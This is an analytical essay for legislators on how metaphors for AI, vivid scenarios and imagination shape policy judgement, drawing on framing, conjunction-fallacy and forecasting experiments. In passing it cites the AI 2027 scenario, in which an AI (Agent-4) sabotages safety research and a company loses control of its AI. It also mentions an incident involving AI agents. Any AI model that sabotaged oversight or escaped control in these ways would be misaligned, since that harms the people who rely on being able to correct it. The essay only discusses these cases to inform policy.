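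Some analysts therefore want governments to prioritise the worst cases. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios*, based on an exercise held with Canada's Privy Council Office in spring 2025, recommends that governments act immediately to assess and address the most challenging scenarios. Defenders of robust planning can reply that their method doesn't always favour mild measures, since the minimax-regret choice in the table was the strictest law. But that result depends on the decision rule. A legislature that insisted on a law that never lost money would reject the inspectors, who cost the state $40 million if progress stalls. To have them in place in case progress is rapid, it would have to accept the risk of that loss.

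## Metaphors and comparisons for AI, and what they do to judgement

A committee choosing between auditors and permanent inspectors will usually hear AI compared with something governments already audit or inspect. Hinton did this when he called the Hugging Face incident a "little Chernobyl". Chernobyl was a power station with a known site, a trained staff and a government that could have shut it down, so a senator who accepts the comparison will probably think of licences and safety inspections. The usual word for the incident, "break-in", comes from burglary and suggests better locks and a prosecution. A senator who thought of the AI agents as escaped animals might want their owner to pay for the damage, since English and American law have long held keepers of dangerous animals liable even when they were careful.

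Each of these comparisons carries assumptions about how fast the danger grows, who can control it and what would reduce it. Because the comparisons are familiar, a legislator may not notice these assumptions and question them as she could if a witness stated them directly.

In the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…*, Matthijs Maas collected 55 comparisons for AI, from "brain" and "black box" to "the new electricity". He argues that a metaphor cannot strictly be wrong, only more or less suitable for a purpose. A metaphor can still mislead by hiding an important feature of the technology or suggesting one it doesn't have.

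### Four common comparisons

| Comparison | Expected path | Who is in control | Law it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool or "normal technology" | Abilities improve steadily, and the wider effects take decades. | The people and organisations that use it | Product safety rules, liability, more work for existing regulators |
| Nuclear weapons | A few states or companies cross a dangerous threshold first, and others follow. | Whoever holds the key materials | Controls on chips and models, inspections, a non-proliferation treaty |
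| New species or agent | Abilities may pass those of people and keep growing. | Possibly nobody, since the system pursues goals of its own | Containment, limits on autonomy, a ban, perhaps legal rights |
| Arms race | Progress is as fast as the keenest rival can make it. | Each side, but only in response to the other | Subsidies and light regulation, or an agreement to slow down together |

Calling AI a tool keeps responsibility with the people who make and use it, which suits a liability law. But unlike a hammer, an AI agent can work for hours without further instructions. Maas warns that treating AI as a product also leaves gaps, because product safety rules may miss both dangers that arise during development and damage to people's rights that is hard to describe as consumer harm.

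The nuclear comparison is strongest where AI depends on scarce equipment, because inspectors can look for large data centres much as they look for uranium enrichment plants. It is weaker for a finished model, which is a computer file that a thief can copy, as Chinese spies do in *AI 2027*. Proposals for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, or of the physics laboratory CERN, also carry assumptions about which problems need an international body and whether governments could set one up.

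"Agent" and "species" both suggest that AI has goals, but they lead to different laws. An agent in the legal sense acts for someone else, as an estate agent does, and may serve the client badly. The usual remedies are contracts, monitoring and penalties. Mustafa Suleyman, then head of Microsoft's AI division, suggested thinking of AI as a new digital species in a 2024 TED talk. People can't make contracts with a species, so this comparison suggests containment. It also suggests a drive to survive and reproduce, which animals acquired through evolution. Companies train AI systems and can retrain or delete them, so the claim that these systems have such a drive needs separate evidence.

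The "arms race" metaphor supports opposite policies, depending on whether a listener focuses on "race" or "arms". A race has a winner, which is a reason to move faster, but two countries that build up arms may both end up less safe, which is a reason to negotiate. A legislator should therefore ask a witness who uses the metaphor what the winner would get and how long the advantage would last. She should also ask how the witness measures who is ahead, because a country could have the best models but trail in how widely its firms use them.

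### The argument over "normal technology"

In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor made the fullest case for comparing AI with earlier inventions. By "normal" they mean that AI will probably spread over decades, as electricity and the internet did, and that people can stay in control of it without drastic new laws. They don't mean that AI is minor, since they count electricity and the internet as normal too.

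Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between progress in AI methods, the building of useful applications, and adoption, when organisations change how they work. Test scores mostly measure progress in methods. Factory owners gained little from electricity when they only replaced a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came about forty years after Edison's first power station, once owners had rearranged their factories and retrained their workers. Hospitals and banks have even more reason to move slowly, because their mistakes can cause serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a sepsis prediction tool that looked accurate in its developer's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases when hospitals used it.

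If the essay is right, legislators will have time to learn from failures and can act through the agencies that already regulate medicine, finance and transport. The essay recommends resilience, including better defences, incident reporting and more expertise in government. It opposes restricting powerful AI to a few trusted actors, because that would concentrate power and create single points of failure. This is a serious objection to the nuclear comparison. A law written to stop superintelligence could do damage if superintelligence never comes.

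The AI Futures Project's reply, *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), disputed that adoption is slow, because many professionals use chatbots without waiting for their employers to reorganise. The more important objection is that some dangers don't depend on wide adoption. The automated research in *AI 2027* needs to be adopted by only one company, which is eager to have it. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that research also needs computing power and slow real-world experiments, which better software cannot always replace.

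The dispute matters more for some bills than for others. The history of electricity is a useful guide to how many office workers will need retraining, because that number depends on how fast employers adopt AI. Forty years of factory records are of little use for the Illinois audits, which concern what a developer's models can do, possibly before any customer has them.

The two camps later wrote a joint article, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They agreed that AI is a normal technology for now, that a system able to do everything people can would not be one, and that transparency and auditing are worthwhile. A legislator can therefore support these measures without choosing between the metaphors.

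### How a comparison gets into law

The Institute for Law & AI review describes five stages at which metaphors can influence policy, starting long before anyone drafts a bill. First, they affect which inventions attract engineers and investors. In the early 2000s, the idea of an electric car as a "computer on wheels" helped keep engineers interested after General Motors cancelled its model. Second, metaphors affect which academics study a technology, and so which harms they find. Third, they help put a harm on the political agenda. Vivid descriptions of injuries helped campaigners against blinding lasers and landmines, though the same approach did less for the campaign against "killer robots". Fourth, metaphors draw policymakers towards some remedies and away from others. Fifth, they influence how legislators define the technology and how courts apply older laws to it.

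The US military described the internet for more than a decade as "cyberspace", a domain of conflict like land, sea, air and space. Maas argues that this expanded the military's role in cybersecurity and supported the creation of US Cyber Command. If officials had thought of the internet as public infrastructure, a civilian agency might have had a better claim to the work. A historical account like this can't show that the word caused the decision, because officials who already wanted a military command would have had good reason to choose that word.

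Court rulings provide better evidence, because judges have to write down their reasoning. American courts in the mid-2000s tended to compare search engines with newspaper editorials when someone sued over censorship. *Zhang v. Baidu* (2014) shows the effect of that comparison. Eight New Yorkers who wrote in favour of democracy in China sued the Chinese search engine Baidu for leaving their work out of its results. Judge Jesse Furman dismissed the case, reasoning that a search engine selects results much as an editor selects stories, and that the First Amendment protected Baidu's choices. The writers would have had a stronger claim if he had compared Baidu with a telephone company, which must carry calls whatever the callers say. He also had precedents to follow, so the comparison was not his only reason.

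Courts face a similar choice about chatbots. Section 230, part of a 1996 US law, protects websites from liability for what their users post. The Regulatory Review's *Why Metaphors Matter in AI Law and Policy* explains that chatbot makers would probably share this protection if courts treated a chatbot like a search engine, but could be liable for its answers if courts treated it as creating the content. In copyright lawsuits over image generators, artists have described the programs as collage tools that paste together stored pictures. Others compare them to an art inspector who measures every painting and keeps no copies. Congress could settle both questions by specifying in a statute who is liable and what training on copyrighted work is allowed, which would leave judges with much less need for comparisons.

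### Crime as a beast or a virus

The best-known evidence that metaphors change policy views comes from experiments about crime. Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011), in *Metaphors We Think With*, gave 485 students at two Californian universities a short report on rising crime in an imaginary city. Half read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city, and half read that it was a virus infecting the city. Both versions gave the same crime figures. Among those who read about a beast, 74% proposed enforcement, such as more police or harsher penalties. Among those who read about a virus, 56% did, and the rest preferred social reforms such as better schools. The great majority of the students named the figures as the part of the report that had influenced them most, and only 3% named the metaphor.

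A single word produced a similar gap. Among 253 American adults online, 71% proposed enforcement after reading "beast" and 54% after reading "virus". Many had asked only for more police, so Thibodeau and Boroditsky reclassified those answers according to what each person thought police were for. The share proposing enforcement then fell to 59% in the beast group and 37% in the virus group, so it was no longer a majority in the virus group. A legislator would care a great deal whether a metaphor changes the majority view, and here that depends on how the researchers classified the answers.

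The position of the metaphor seemed to matter too. When it opened the report, 40% of the beast group and 22% of the virus group chose to investigate the police or prisons instead of schools or the economy. A separate experiment put the metaphor in the last sentence and found no such gap. Thibodeau and Boroditsky concluded that an early metaphor affects how people interpret the facts that follow it. In *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* (2013), they reported that metaphors also influenced people who chose from a list of policies.

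Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, repeated the version of the crime-metaphor experiment that gave people a list of policies. They added a group that read "crime is a problem", and in two of their four experiments they asked for people's views both before and after reading. They tested 253 Dutch adults and then 259, 252 and 1,026 Americans, all online. Participants ranked five policies, and the metaphor made no detectable difference to their rankings in any of the four experiments. In the largest, participants' top two choices included an average of 1.05 enforcement policies for "beast", 1.09 for "virus" and 1.10 for "problem".

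Reading about crime did make a difference, whichever word participants had read. The average rose from 1.16 to 1.44 among the Dutch participants and from 0.75 to 1.15 in the first American group. A briefing on AI-assisted cyber attacks might likewise increase support for strict laws, even if the briefer chose her metaphors carefully.

These results cast doubt on the original finding but don't refute it. Steen and colleagues did not repeat the first version of the task, in which people wrote their own proposals. A metaphor may affect what comes to mind first and matter less once people are given options to choose from. If so, it would influence an aide deciding what to draft more than a member voting on a finished bill. Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015), in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, found that public opinion on crime had shifted since their earlier work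 but the metaphors still had some influence.

### Experiments on war and on AI

A less familiar metaphor can also reduce support for a policy. For *Evaluating the Influence of Metaphor in News on Foreign-Policy Support*, Ahrens, Burgers and Zhong (2022) wrote a newspaper opinion piece calling for United Nations troops to intervene between two invented countries. Readers saw a version with familiar metaphors, such as a region "trapped" in war, one with less familiar metaphors, such as "entangled", or one in plain wording. The first two experiments, with 331 and 301 Americans online, found no direct effect on support for the policy. In the third, which had 608 participants and a plan registered in advance, agreement on a seven-point scale averaged 4.89 after the less familiar metaphors, compared with 5.38 after the familiar ones and 5.36 after plain wording.

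Ahrens and colleagues varied the wording of the same underlying images, so their results are little help in choosing between quite different comparisons, such as electricity and nuclear weapons. They also cite several reviews that pool many earlier experiments, which found, on average, that metaphors were slightly more persuasive than literal language, though results varied a good deal.

There is less research on AI itself. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer, Paintsil and colleagues, 2021) tested two ways of describing AI in a nationally representative online survey. People who read about AI as "social progress" supported it more than people who read about it as "Pandora's box". Pictures, including menacing AIs from films, had no effect by themselves, but they changed the effect of the text. The results don't show whether the first text raised support or the second lowered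 it. "Social progress" is also hardly a metaphor, so the experiment is better evidence that hopeful and alarming accounts of AI lead to different opinions than that metaphors affect opinion.

The FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) reports the most direct tests of AI metaphors. The institute, a non-profit that studies how to communicate social issues, ran three online surveys of 7,867 American adults between July 2022 and March 2023. Participants read either a short message about AI or no message. Agreement that biased generative AI causes harm rose by 1.75%, too little to rule out chance, when the message said that AI results often "echo" society's biases. It rose by 6.5% when the message added that AI echoes the interests of powerful people. Belief that AI is unbiased fell by about 4% when the message said that AI "amplifies" bias.

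The changes are modest, and the metaphors may not have caused them. The comparison group read nothing, so a plain explanation of biased data might have worked just as well. The successful "echo" message also contained an argument about power that the weaker message lacked. The institute also asked about support for regulation, but the results it published for the metaphors concern beliefs about bias and harm.

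The FrameWorks Institute's work on definitions may matter more for capability scenarios. The institute recommends defining AI as a computer process that finds patterns in large amounts of data, and adding that it is not conscious the way people are. In focus groups and interviews, this seemed to reassure people who had worried that AI might take over. The institute counts that as a success because it wants the public to focus on social harms that people can control. But a system would not have to be conscious to sabotage safety research, as Agent-4 does in *AI 2027*, so a legislator who hears only this definition may dismiss a danger it doesn't address.

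### What a briefer can do

The simplest precaution is to say where a comparison stops working. A briefer who calls AI the new electricity could add that an AI model, unlike a power station, can be copied quickly. Another precaution is to offer two conflicting comparisons. For example, AI may resemble electricity in that hospitals take a long time to reorganise around it, and a weapon design in that a thief can easily pass on a stolen model. Maas similarly suggests that lawmakers consider which other metaphors might fit and what each one hides.

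None of these experiments tested either precaution. Stating a metaphor's limits could fail if people remember the image and forget the warning. A legislator who hears two comparisons may keep the one that suits her party. Thibodeau and Boroditsky's experiments offer some support for giving the facts first and the metaphor last, but that support depends on a disputed effect. The participants in all these studies were students or members of the public, and a field experiment with American state legislators compared narratives and issue frames, not rival metaphors.

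The case for plain wording is a little better. In the largest crime experiment, calling crime a "problem" had the same effect as calling it a "beast" or a "virus", and in the largest war experiment, literal wording did as well as the unfamiliar metaphors or better. A briefer explaining to a committee how a model can be stolen could therefore say that the model is a file, how large it is and who has access to it, and offer a comparison only if a member asks for one.

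## Whether vivid stories make people too sure

Suppose a briefer explains to a committee how a thief could copy an AI model, then adds that Chinese spies take the file in February, that the theft keeps the race with China close, and that the company therefore refuses to shelve a system it can't trust. The added events will make her account easier to follow, and perhaps easier to believe, but each one makes the whole account less likely to come true.

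### Ten likely steps

A story comes true only if every step in it happens. If a story has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of the whole story is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11%. Even if each step has a 90% chance, the chance of the whole story is only about 35%.

Adding a step to a scenario can never make it more probable. Out of 100 possible futures, those in which spies steal a model and a company loses control of its AI can't outnumber those in which a company loses control of its AI, because the second group includes every future in the first. Psychologists call it the conjunction fallacy when people judge two events together to be more probable than one of them alone.

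Sceptics can make a scenario look too unlikely by multiplying the chances of its steps as if the steps were unconnected. Suppose a witness gives each of ten steps an even chance and multiplies them to get about 0.1%. If the first step has an even chance, but each of the other nine has a 90% chance once the one before it has happened, the answer is about 19%. In *AI 2027*, for example, a company that has automated programming finds it much easier to automate the rest of AI research. A legislator who hears a very small number should ask whether the chance of each step was estimated assuming the earlier steps had happened.

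### Professional forecasters and an invasion of Poland

The best-known evidence that detail can make a story seem more likely comes partly from professional forecasters. For *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work.

One group of forecasters estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the chance that Russia would invade Poland and the two superpowers would suspend relations. The average estimate was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion followed by the suspension. (These are geometric means, which keep a few very high answers from dominating.) The forecasters rated the longer story more than three times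 as likely, even though it required an extra event.

The gap was smaller on a question about oil. Forecasters gave a 0.22% chance to a 30% drop in American oil consumption, and 0.36% to the same drop together with a dramatic rise in prices. Among 245 Canadian undergraduates, the average estimate was 2.2% for a flood somewhere in North America that drowned more than 1,000 people, and 3.1% for a Californian earthquake that caused such a flood.

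In each of these examples, the added event offers a reason for the outcome. It is easier to judge how likely a diplomatic break would be after an invasion than how likely both are to happen. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people start from the easier, higher figure and don't lower it enough. In another experiment that supports this, they asked 115 students whether a randomly chosen man was more likely to have had a heart attack, or to have had a heart attack and be over 55. The second answer can't be more likely, but 58% chose it. When the heart attack and the age belonged to two unconnected men, only 29% of a new group chose the combination.

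The connection between events therefore seems to matter more than the amount of detail. A writer who builds a scenario by asking what would happen next will produce almost entirely connected events. Tversky and Kahneman accepted that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible, but they thought scenarios could badly mislead people who used them mainly to judge probabilities. They wrote that scenarios often provide "illusory insight".

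Another possible explanation for the Istanbul results is that the longer version reminded forecasters of a real danger. Each forecaster saw only one version, so none of them contradicted themselves, and those who read about the break alone may not have thought of Poland. If so, 0.14% may have been the worse estimate. The two averages can't both be right, but the experiment doesn't show which was closer to the truth. A detailed AI scenario could likewise inflate a legislator's sensible estimate or correct one that was too low.

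### Imagining an event

Imagining an outcome can be enough to make it seem more likely, even without a detailed story. In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) asked 97 undergraduates before the 1976 presidential election to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined Carter winning thought his victory was more likely than those who imagined Ford winning did. Asking some students to also explain the result they had imagined made no further difference.

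His other experiment had a more mixed result. Of 93 undergraduates, those who imagined a good season for a college football team were more likely to predict an invitation to a major end-of-season game. They did not predict a better win-loss record, even though the invitation depends largely on that record.

Imagining can also change what people do. *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues, 2012) describes experiments that Gregory and colleagues published in 1982. People who imagined winning a contest or being arrested for a crime came to believe more strongly that it could happen to them. Homeowners who imagined enjoying cable television were later more likely to subscribe.

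*Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (Koehler, 1991) reviews such experiments and concludes that people who explain or imagine a possibility become more confident that it is true. Koehler argues that they temporarily assume it is true and ask how well it would account for what they know. This changes how they see the problem, how they weigh the evidence and what information they look for, so they give other possibilities too little attention. Any task that makes people treat a hypothesis as true should have the same effect.

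That would include several of the exercises that people recommend to legislators. A player in a tabletop exercise treats an AI crisis as real for a few hours. An aide who tests a bill by writing a story in which it works has to assume for a while that it works, and may become too confident in it. The workshop participants who predicted an earlier arrival of superintelligence after writing out their expectations may have found a gap in their thinking, as Kokotajlo believed, or they may have shown the effect that Koehler describes. The workshops had no comparison group that could show which explanation is right.

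Sherman and colleagues found that imagining a disease could raise people's estimates of their chance of catching it if it was easy to imagine, and lower them if it was hard. A legislator can readily picture terrorists releasing a virus, but it is much harder to picture officials handing over one decision after another to AI systems until nobody can take them back. If she judges by ease of imagination, she will probably worry more about the virus, whatever the odds. A vivid story about the slower danger might then make her judgement more balanced.

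Repetition can add to the effect, at least for emotional events. In *Get Real* (Szpunar and Schacter, 2013), 30 students at Boston University imagined 90 meetings with people they knew, a third pleasant, a third unpleasant and a third neutral. On a later day, they imagined some of the meetings once more and others four more times, then rated how plausible each was on a five-point scale. Unpleasant meetings averaged 2.27 when imagined once that day and 2.77 when imagined four times. The averages for pleasant meetings were 2.47 and 2.81. For neutral meetings they were 2.66 and 2.79, a difference that could have been due to chance.

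The students whose plausibility ratings rose most also reported the largest gains in how easily and in how much detail they imagined the events, and in how strongly they felt about them. This correlation doesn't show that detail caused the rise. Emotional events also seemed less plausible than neutral ones at first, and repetition only brought them level. But a senator who hears four witnesses describe the same frightening scenario may find it more plausible by the fourth, even if the later witnesses add no evidence.

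All these experiments involved familiar things, such as elections, football, crime and friends. Nobody knows whether imagining an unfamiliar event, such as the arrival of superintelligence, has a larger or smaller effect. It could be larger because people have fewer facts to constrain their estimates, or smaller because they may find the event harder to imagine.

### Asking for numbers out of 100

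People make fewer conjunction errors when they estimate numbers of people instead of percentages. Tversky and Kahneman asked Canadian students with no training in statistics what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were both over 55 and had had one. Of 147 students, 65% gave a higher figure for the men who met both conditions. The error rate fell to 25% among other students, who estimated how many of 100 men were in each group. It fell to 11% when students also estimated how many of the 100 were over 55 before estimating how many met both conditions. Someone who pictures 100 individual men can see that the men over 55 who had heart attacks are included among all the men who had them.

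Later work suggests that counting helps with some problems more than others. The most famous conjunction problem describes Linda, an outspoken woman who cared deeply about social justice as a student, and asks how likely she is to be a bank teller and how likely she is to be a feminist bank teller. Ralph Hertwig believed that asking for numbers of people would remove the error, and that some people had misread the word "and". Daniel Kahneman disagreed in part, so they ran a joint test with Barbara Mellers as referee. *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001) found that asking for numbers did not remove the error by itself. With some wordings, removing the unrelated answer options as well made the error disappear.

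Chandrashekar and colleagues (2021), in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, repeated the test with 1,032 people. They found the conjunction effect again for Linda, even when people gave numbers, but not for a second character called James. FORRT's *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, records the result as mixed. People do commit the fallacy, but how often they do so depends a good deal on the example.

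A briefer can apply the method to AI by asking committee members to imagine 100 ways the next five years could go. She might first ask in how many of them AI systems do most AI research, and then in how many of those a company also loses control of an AI system. A member who answers 40 and then 10 has given both events together a 10% chance, and can see that this is lower than the 40% chance of the first alone.

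This only works if the briefer asks the committee both questions. A legislator who reads a scenario without the briefer has no shorter version to compare it with, like the forecasters who saw only the invasion of Poland. The easiest remedy is to state the ending by itself at the top of the scenario and ask readers to write down its probability before they read on.

### An unlikely story with a likely ending

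A detailed scenario can be improbable, but scenario writers can rightly reply that its ending may still be quite likely, because other paths may lead to the same outcome.

Suppose a story ends with a company using a powerful AI system that it has reason to distrust. In the written version, the company does so because foreign spies have stolen its previous model and its lead has shrunk. But the company could also do so because a domestic rival is close behind, investors demand a return, or the armed forces insist on having the system. The table shows what happens if each path has ten steps, each with an 80% chance, as before. The numbers are invented.

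| What has to happen | Chance |
|---|---|
| The path in the story, with all ten steps | 11% |
| Any one of four such paths, if no two can happen together | 43% |
| Any one of four such paths, if they are independent of one another | 37% |
| Only three of the ten steps in the story, because the rest are decoration | 51% |

The last row probably describes many scenarios better than the others. Whether spies steal a model in February or June may not affect anything a legislator cares about. A critic who counts every date and name as a necessary step will make the ending look far less likely than it is.

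Readers can't check this argument fully, though, because the other paths are not on the page and an author can always say that there are more. Legislators can address this by asking the author for two probabilities, one for the story as written and one for the ending by any path. If the author says 2% and 40%, a bill that deals only with foreign spies will miss most of the danger.

Reassuring stories have the same weakness as frightening ones. Suppose a safety plan has ten safeguards, all of which must hold, and each has a 95% chance of holding if the earlier ones do. The plan has about a 40% chance of failing. Tversky and Kahneman warned that people who think in scenarios tend to favour the careful plan that succeeds through a series of likely steps, and to neglect the many ways it could fail, each unlikely on its own. An international agreement to delay superintelligence, as in *AI 2040*,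 depends on many things going right, as does a company's promise to notice a dangerous system in time.

### A talk at Harvard

The closest evidence about AI comes from a public event at Harvard on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes on why sufficiently advanced AI could cause human extinction. Greg Kestin of Harvard's physics department then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments he had collected beforehand, and the audience asked questions for about 13 more.

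*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of 89 audience members, taken before and after the event. They estimated how likely AI was to cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, if companies developed it largely unimpeded. The median estimate rose from 50% to 70%.

That rise looks larger than it was because people chose from seven ranges, and the two medians are the midpoints of neighbouring ranges, 40–60% and 60–80%. The average estimate rose by only about six percentage points, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Fifty-four people did not change their answer, 29 raised it and six lowered it.

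The audience's average confidence in these estimates also rose, from 2.72 to 3.02 on a scale from 1 (a pure guess) to 5 (a firm and unchangeable view). The share who were very or completely confident went from 17% to 28%. Confidence rose most, by 0.80, among the 15 people who had known little about the subject. Nine of them raised their estimate of the risk and none lowered it. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it.

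Kestin and Soares had no control group that heard a different talk or no talk. The audience had chosen to attend an event about a book with an alarming title, and about half of the roughly 180 people there are missing from the matched results. Soares was the speaker and a co-author of the study, so people who had just listened to him may have felt some pressure to agree, although the survey was anonymous. The event was an argument and a discussion, so the study does not directly test the effect of a vivid story.

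Even a reliable rise in confidence would not prove overconfidence, because someone who knows little about a subject and spends an hour learning about it will often have good reason to feel surer. To show that people are too sure, researchers have to compare their certainty with the right answers. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) describe earlier studies in which answers that people had called absolutely certain were wrong about 20% of the time, even though those people had been willing to bet money on their certainty. Nobody can check the Harvard audience's answers this way.

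A rougher check is to compare these estimates with other people's. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers answered a similar question, and their median answer was 5%. Some of the gap is reasonable, because the Harvard question added the condition that companies go largely unimpeded and AI had advanced a good deal in between. Most of the gap also existed before Soares began to speak.

The newcomers' results are still a reason for caution. Before the event, people gave much the same estimates however much they knew about the subject. Afterwards, those who knew less gave higher ones. They may have learned something the others already knew and had allowed for, or they may have lacked the knowledge to question what they heard. A committee of mostly newcomers could guard against the second possibility by hearing from a well-prepared sceptic before members settle on a view.

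### Essays for blog readers and AI experts

An earlier experiment did have a control group. In 2016 the blogger Scott Alexander, who later rewrote the text of *AI 2027*, gave about 3,000 of his readers one of five essays, chosen by the last digit of their date of birth. Four were about the risks of AI, and the fifth, the control, was about whether the universe is a simulation. Slate Star Codex's *AI Persuasion Experiment Results* reports that concern about AI risk rose by about half a point on a ten-point scale, and that people who had read about AI were significantly more concerned than those who had read the control essay. About two-thirds of the effect remained a month later.

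The four AI essays did not differ significantly in their effect, though one answered a list of questions and another read like an academic summary. This is weak evidence that style matters less than either advocates or critics of storytelling expect, because the readers had sought out Alexander's blog and one of the essays was his own. He also asked how concerned readers were and how likely they thought various outcomes were, but not how sure they were of their answers.

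AI experts' views have proved harder to change. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 experts, mostly academic researchers, and randomly assigned each one of four short readings. One was an excerpt from *Situational Awareness*, in which Leopold Aschenbrenner sets out a vivid and emotional scenario of the near future. The others were a summary of safety concerns by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, an older warning about technology in general, and, for comparison, a news article that did not mention extinction. Before and after reading, the experts rated their agreement with nine statements, including one that catastrophic risks from AI are generally overstated.

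Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance, and the vivid scenario drew much the same response as the news article. The experts found Russell's summary the most convincing of the four. One expert, when asked what was wrong with the reading, said it had "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events".

The experts may have had settled views that a few minutes of reading could not change, which would fit the Harvard result that familiarity goes with smaller changes. But only about one in ten of the people Field emailed took part, and only 87 got past the reading, or about 22 for each text if people dropped out evenly. With groups that small, the survey could easily have missed a change as modest as the one among Alexander's readers.

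## Whether several scenarios correct overconfidence

If one vivid scenario can make a legislator too sure of its outcome, the obvious remedy is to give her other scenarios with different outcomes. Some advocates of scenario planning claim that this works for policymakers. *Increasing preparedness for extreme events using plausibility-based scenario planning*, which draws lessons from COVID-19, argues that plausible scenarios can reduce overconfidence that business will continue as usual.

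When people give a range that they are 95% sure contains the answer, the range is usually too narrow. Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal mention two possible reasons in *When providing optimistic and pessimistic scenarios can be detrimental* (2019). People may start from the figure they think most likely and not move far enough away from it, or they may be unable to imagine why the answer would fall outside their range. An optimistic and a pessimistic scenario should help with both problems, because each describes how an unusual outcome could come about.

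### The early experiments

In 1987 Schnaars and Topol gave people optimistic, pessimistic and middle scenarios and asked them to forecast from a series of past figures. According to Goodwin and colleagues, the scenarios made forecasters more confident but no more accurate. The middle scenario may contribute to overconfidence, because readers can settle on it and ignore the extremes.

The next two experiments seemed to contradict each other. Schoemaker (1993), in *Multiple scenario development*, asked MBA students to answer business questions of their own choosing, such as a firm's market share, with an estimate and a range around it. The students gave wider ranges after working with scenarios. Kuhn and Sniezek (1996), in *Confidence and uncertainty in judgmental forecasting*, gave 186 psychology undergraduates one scenario, two scenarios or none, then asked them to forecast figures such as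 the world's population and Chicago's murder rate over the next fifty years. Students who read any scenario were more confident in their forecasts than those who read none, and those who read two conflicting scenarios were no less confident than those who read one.

In *Effect of scenario planning on field experts' judgment of long-range investment decisions*, Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014) point out that the MBA students knew more about their questions, and that Schoemaker had no control group. His students might have widened their ranges simply because he asked them to think again.

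The two experiments also measured different things. Schoemaker looked at the width of people's ranges, while Kuhn and Sniezek found an increase in people's stated confidence. Kuhn and Sniezek also asked for ranges, and the number and type of scenarios did affect those, even though conflicting scenarios had not lowered confidence.

In *Scenarios as channels of forecast advice*, Önkal, Sayim and Gönül (2013) gave participants past figures and a computer model's forecasts, together with a best-case scenario, a worst-case scenario, both or neither. According to Goodwin and colleagues, scenarios increased confidence in this experiment too, although the forecasts were ranges.

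### Wider ranges and greater confidence

A person can widen her range and become more confident without changing her mind, because a wider range is more likely to contain the right date. Suppose an aide predicts that AI will start doing most AI research in 2034, give or take two years, and is 40% sure of that range. If her beliefs follow a bell curve centered on 2034, she should be about 81% sure of a range of five years either way.

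She can also become too sure even as she widens her range. Suppose she reads several scenarios and says "give or take three years, and I'm 80% sure". Her range is now a year wider on each side, but her confidence has risen much more than that justifies. Her first answer implied a two-thirds chance that the date would fall between about 2030 and 2038, while her new answer implies the same chance for about 2032 to 2036. Someone who looked only at her range would wrongly conclude that the scenarios had made her more cautious.

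Extra reading can raise confidence in this way because people feel better informed. Research on company earnings forecasts, which Goodwin and colleagues cite, found that additional information raised forecasters' confidence more than its value warranted. Five AI scenarios contain a lot of information, and a legislator who has worked through them may well feel she now understands the subject.

### Sixty-eight students and six products

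Goodwin and colleagues tested both accuracy and confidence with 68 business students completing a forecasting course at Bilkent University in Turkey. The students saw graphs of weekly demand for six phones and tablets over the past 20 weeks. For each product, they forecast the next week's demand, said how sure they were that the true figure would be within 5% of their forecast, and decided how many units to make.

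The researchers generated the demand figures by adding random variation to a constant 125 units, so the best forecast for every product was 125 and any trend a student saw was due to chance. Demand was fairly steady for three of the products and erratic for three.

One group saw only the graphs. The other two also read an optimistic and a pessimistic paragraph about each product, worded mildly for one group and strongly for the other. For one phone, the optimistic paragraph praised its features and price, while the pessimistic one described a dispute with the supplier of a key part.

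| Group | People | Average error, in units | Implied spread, steady products (true value 12.5) | Implied spread, erratic products (true value 25) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No scenarios | 23 | 16.88 | 4.8 | 5.4 |
| Mild scenarios | 23 | 24.27 | 5.5 | 6.3 |
| Strong scenarios | 22 | 23.37 | 5.4 | 5.3 |
| Forecasting software | – | 10.67 | 13.1 | 27.7 |

The students who read scenarios made considerably larger errors than those who saw only the graphs. Whether the wording was strong or mild made no significant difference.

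The spread in the table is the standard deviation, which measures how far demand typically differs from its average. The students never stated one, so Goodwin and colleagues inferred it from their confidence. For example, a student might forecast 140 units and be 80% sure of being within 5%. Her range would run from 133 to 147, a width of 14 units. On a bell curve, the middle 80% of outcomes covers 2.56 standard deviations, so she is acting as if the standard deviation were 14 divided by 2.56, about 5.5 units.

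Of the 408 standard deviations inferred in this way, only six were too high. The students also gave much the same answers for steady and erratic products. Someone who correctly forecast 125 units should have been about 38% sure of being within 5% on a steady product and only about 20% sure on an erratic one. A standard deviation of 5 units corresponds to being 79% sure. The scenarios did not significantly improve the results.

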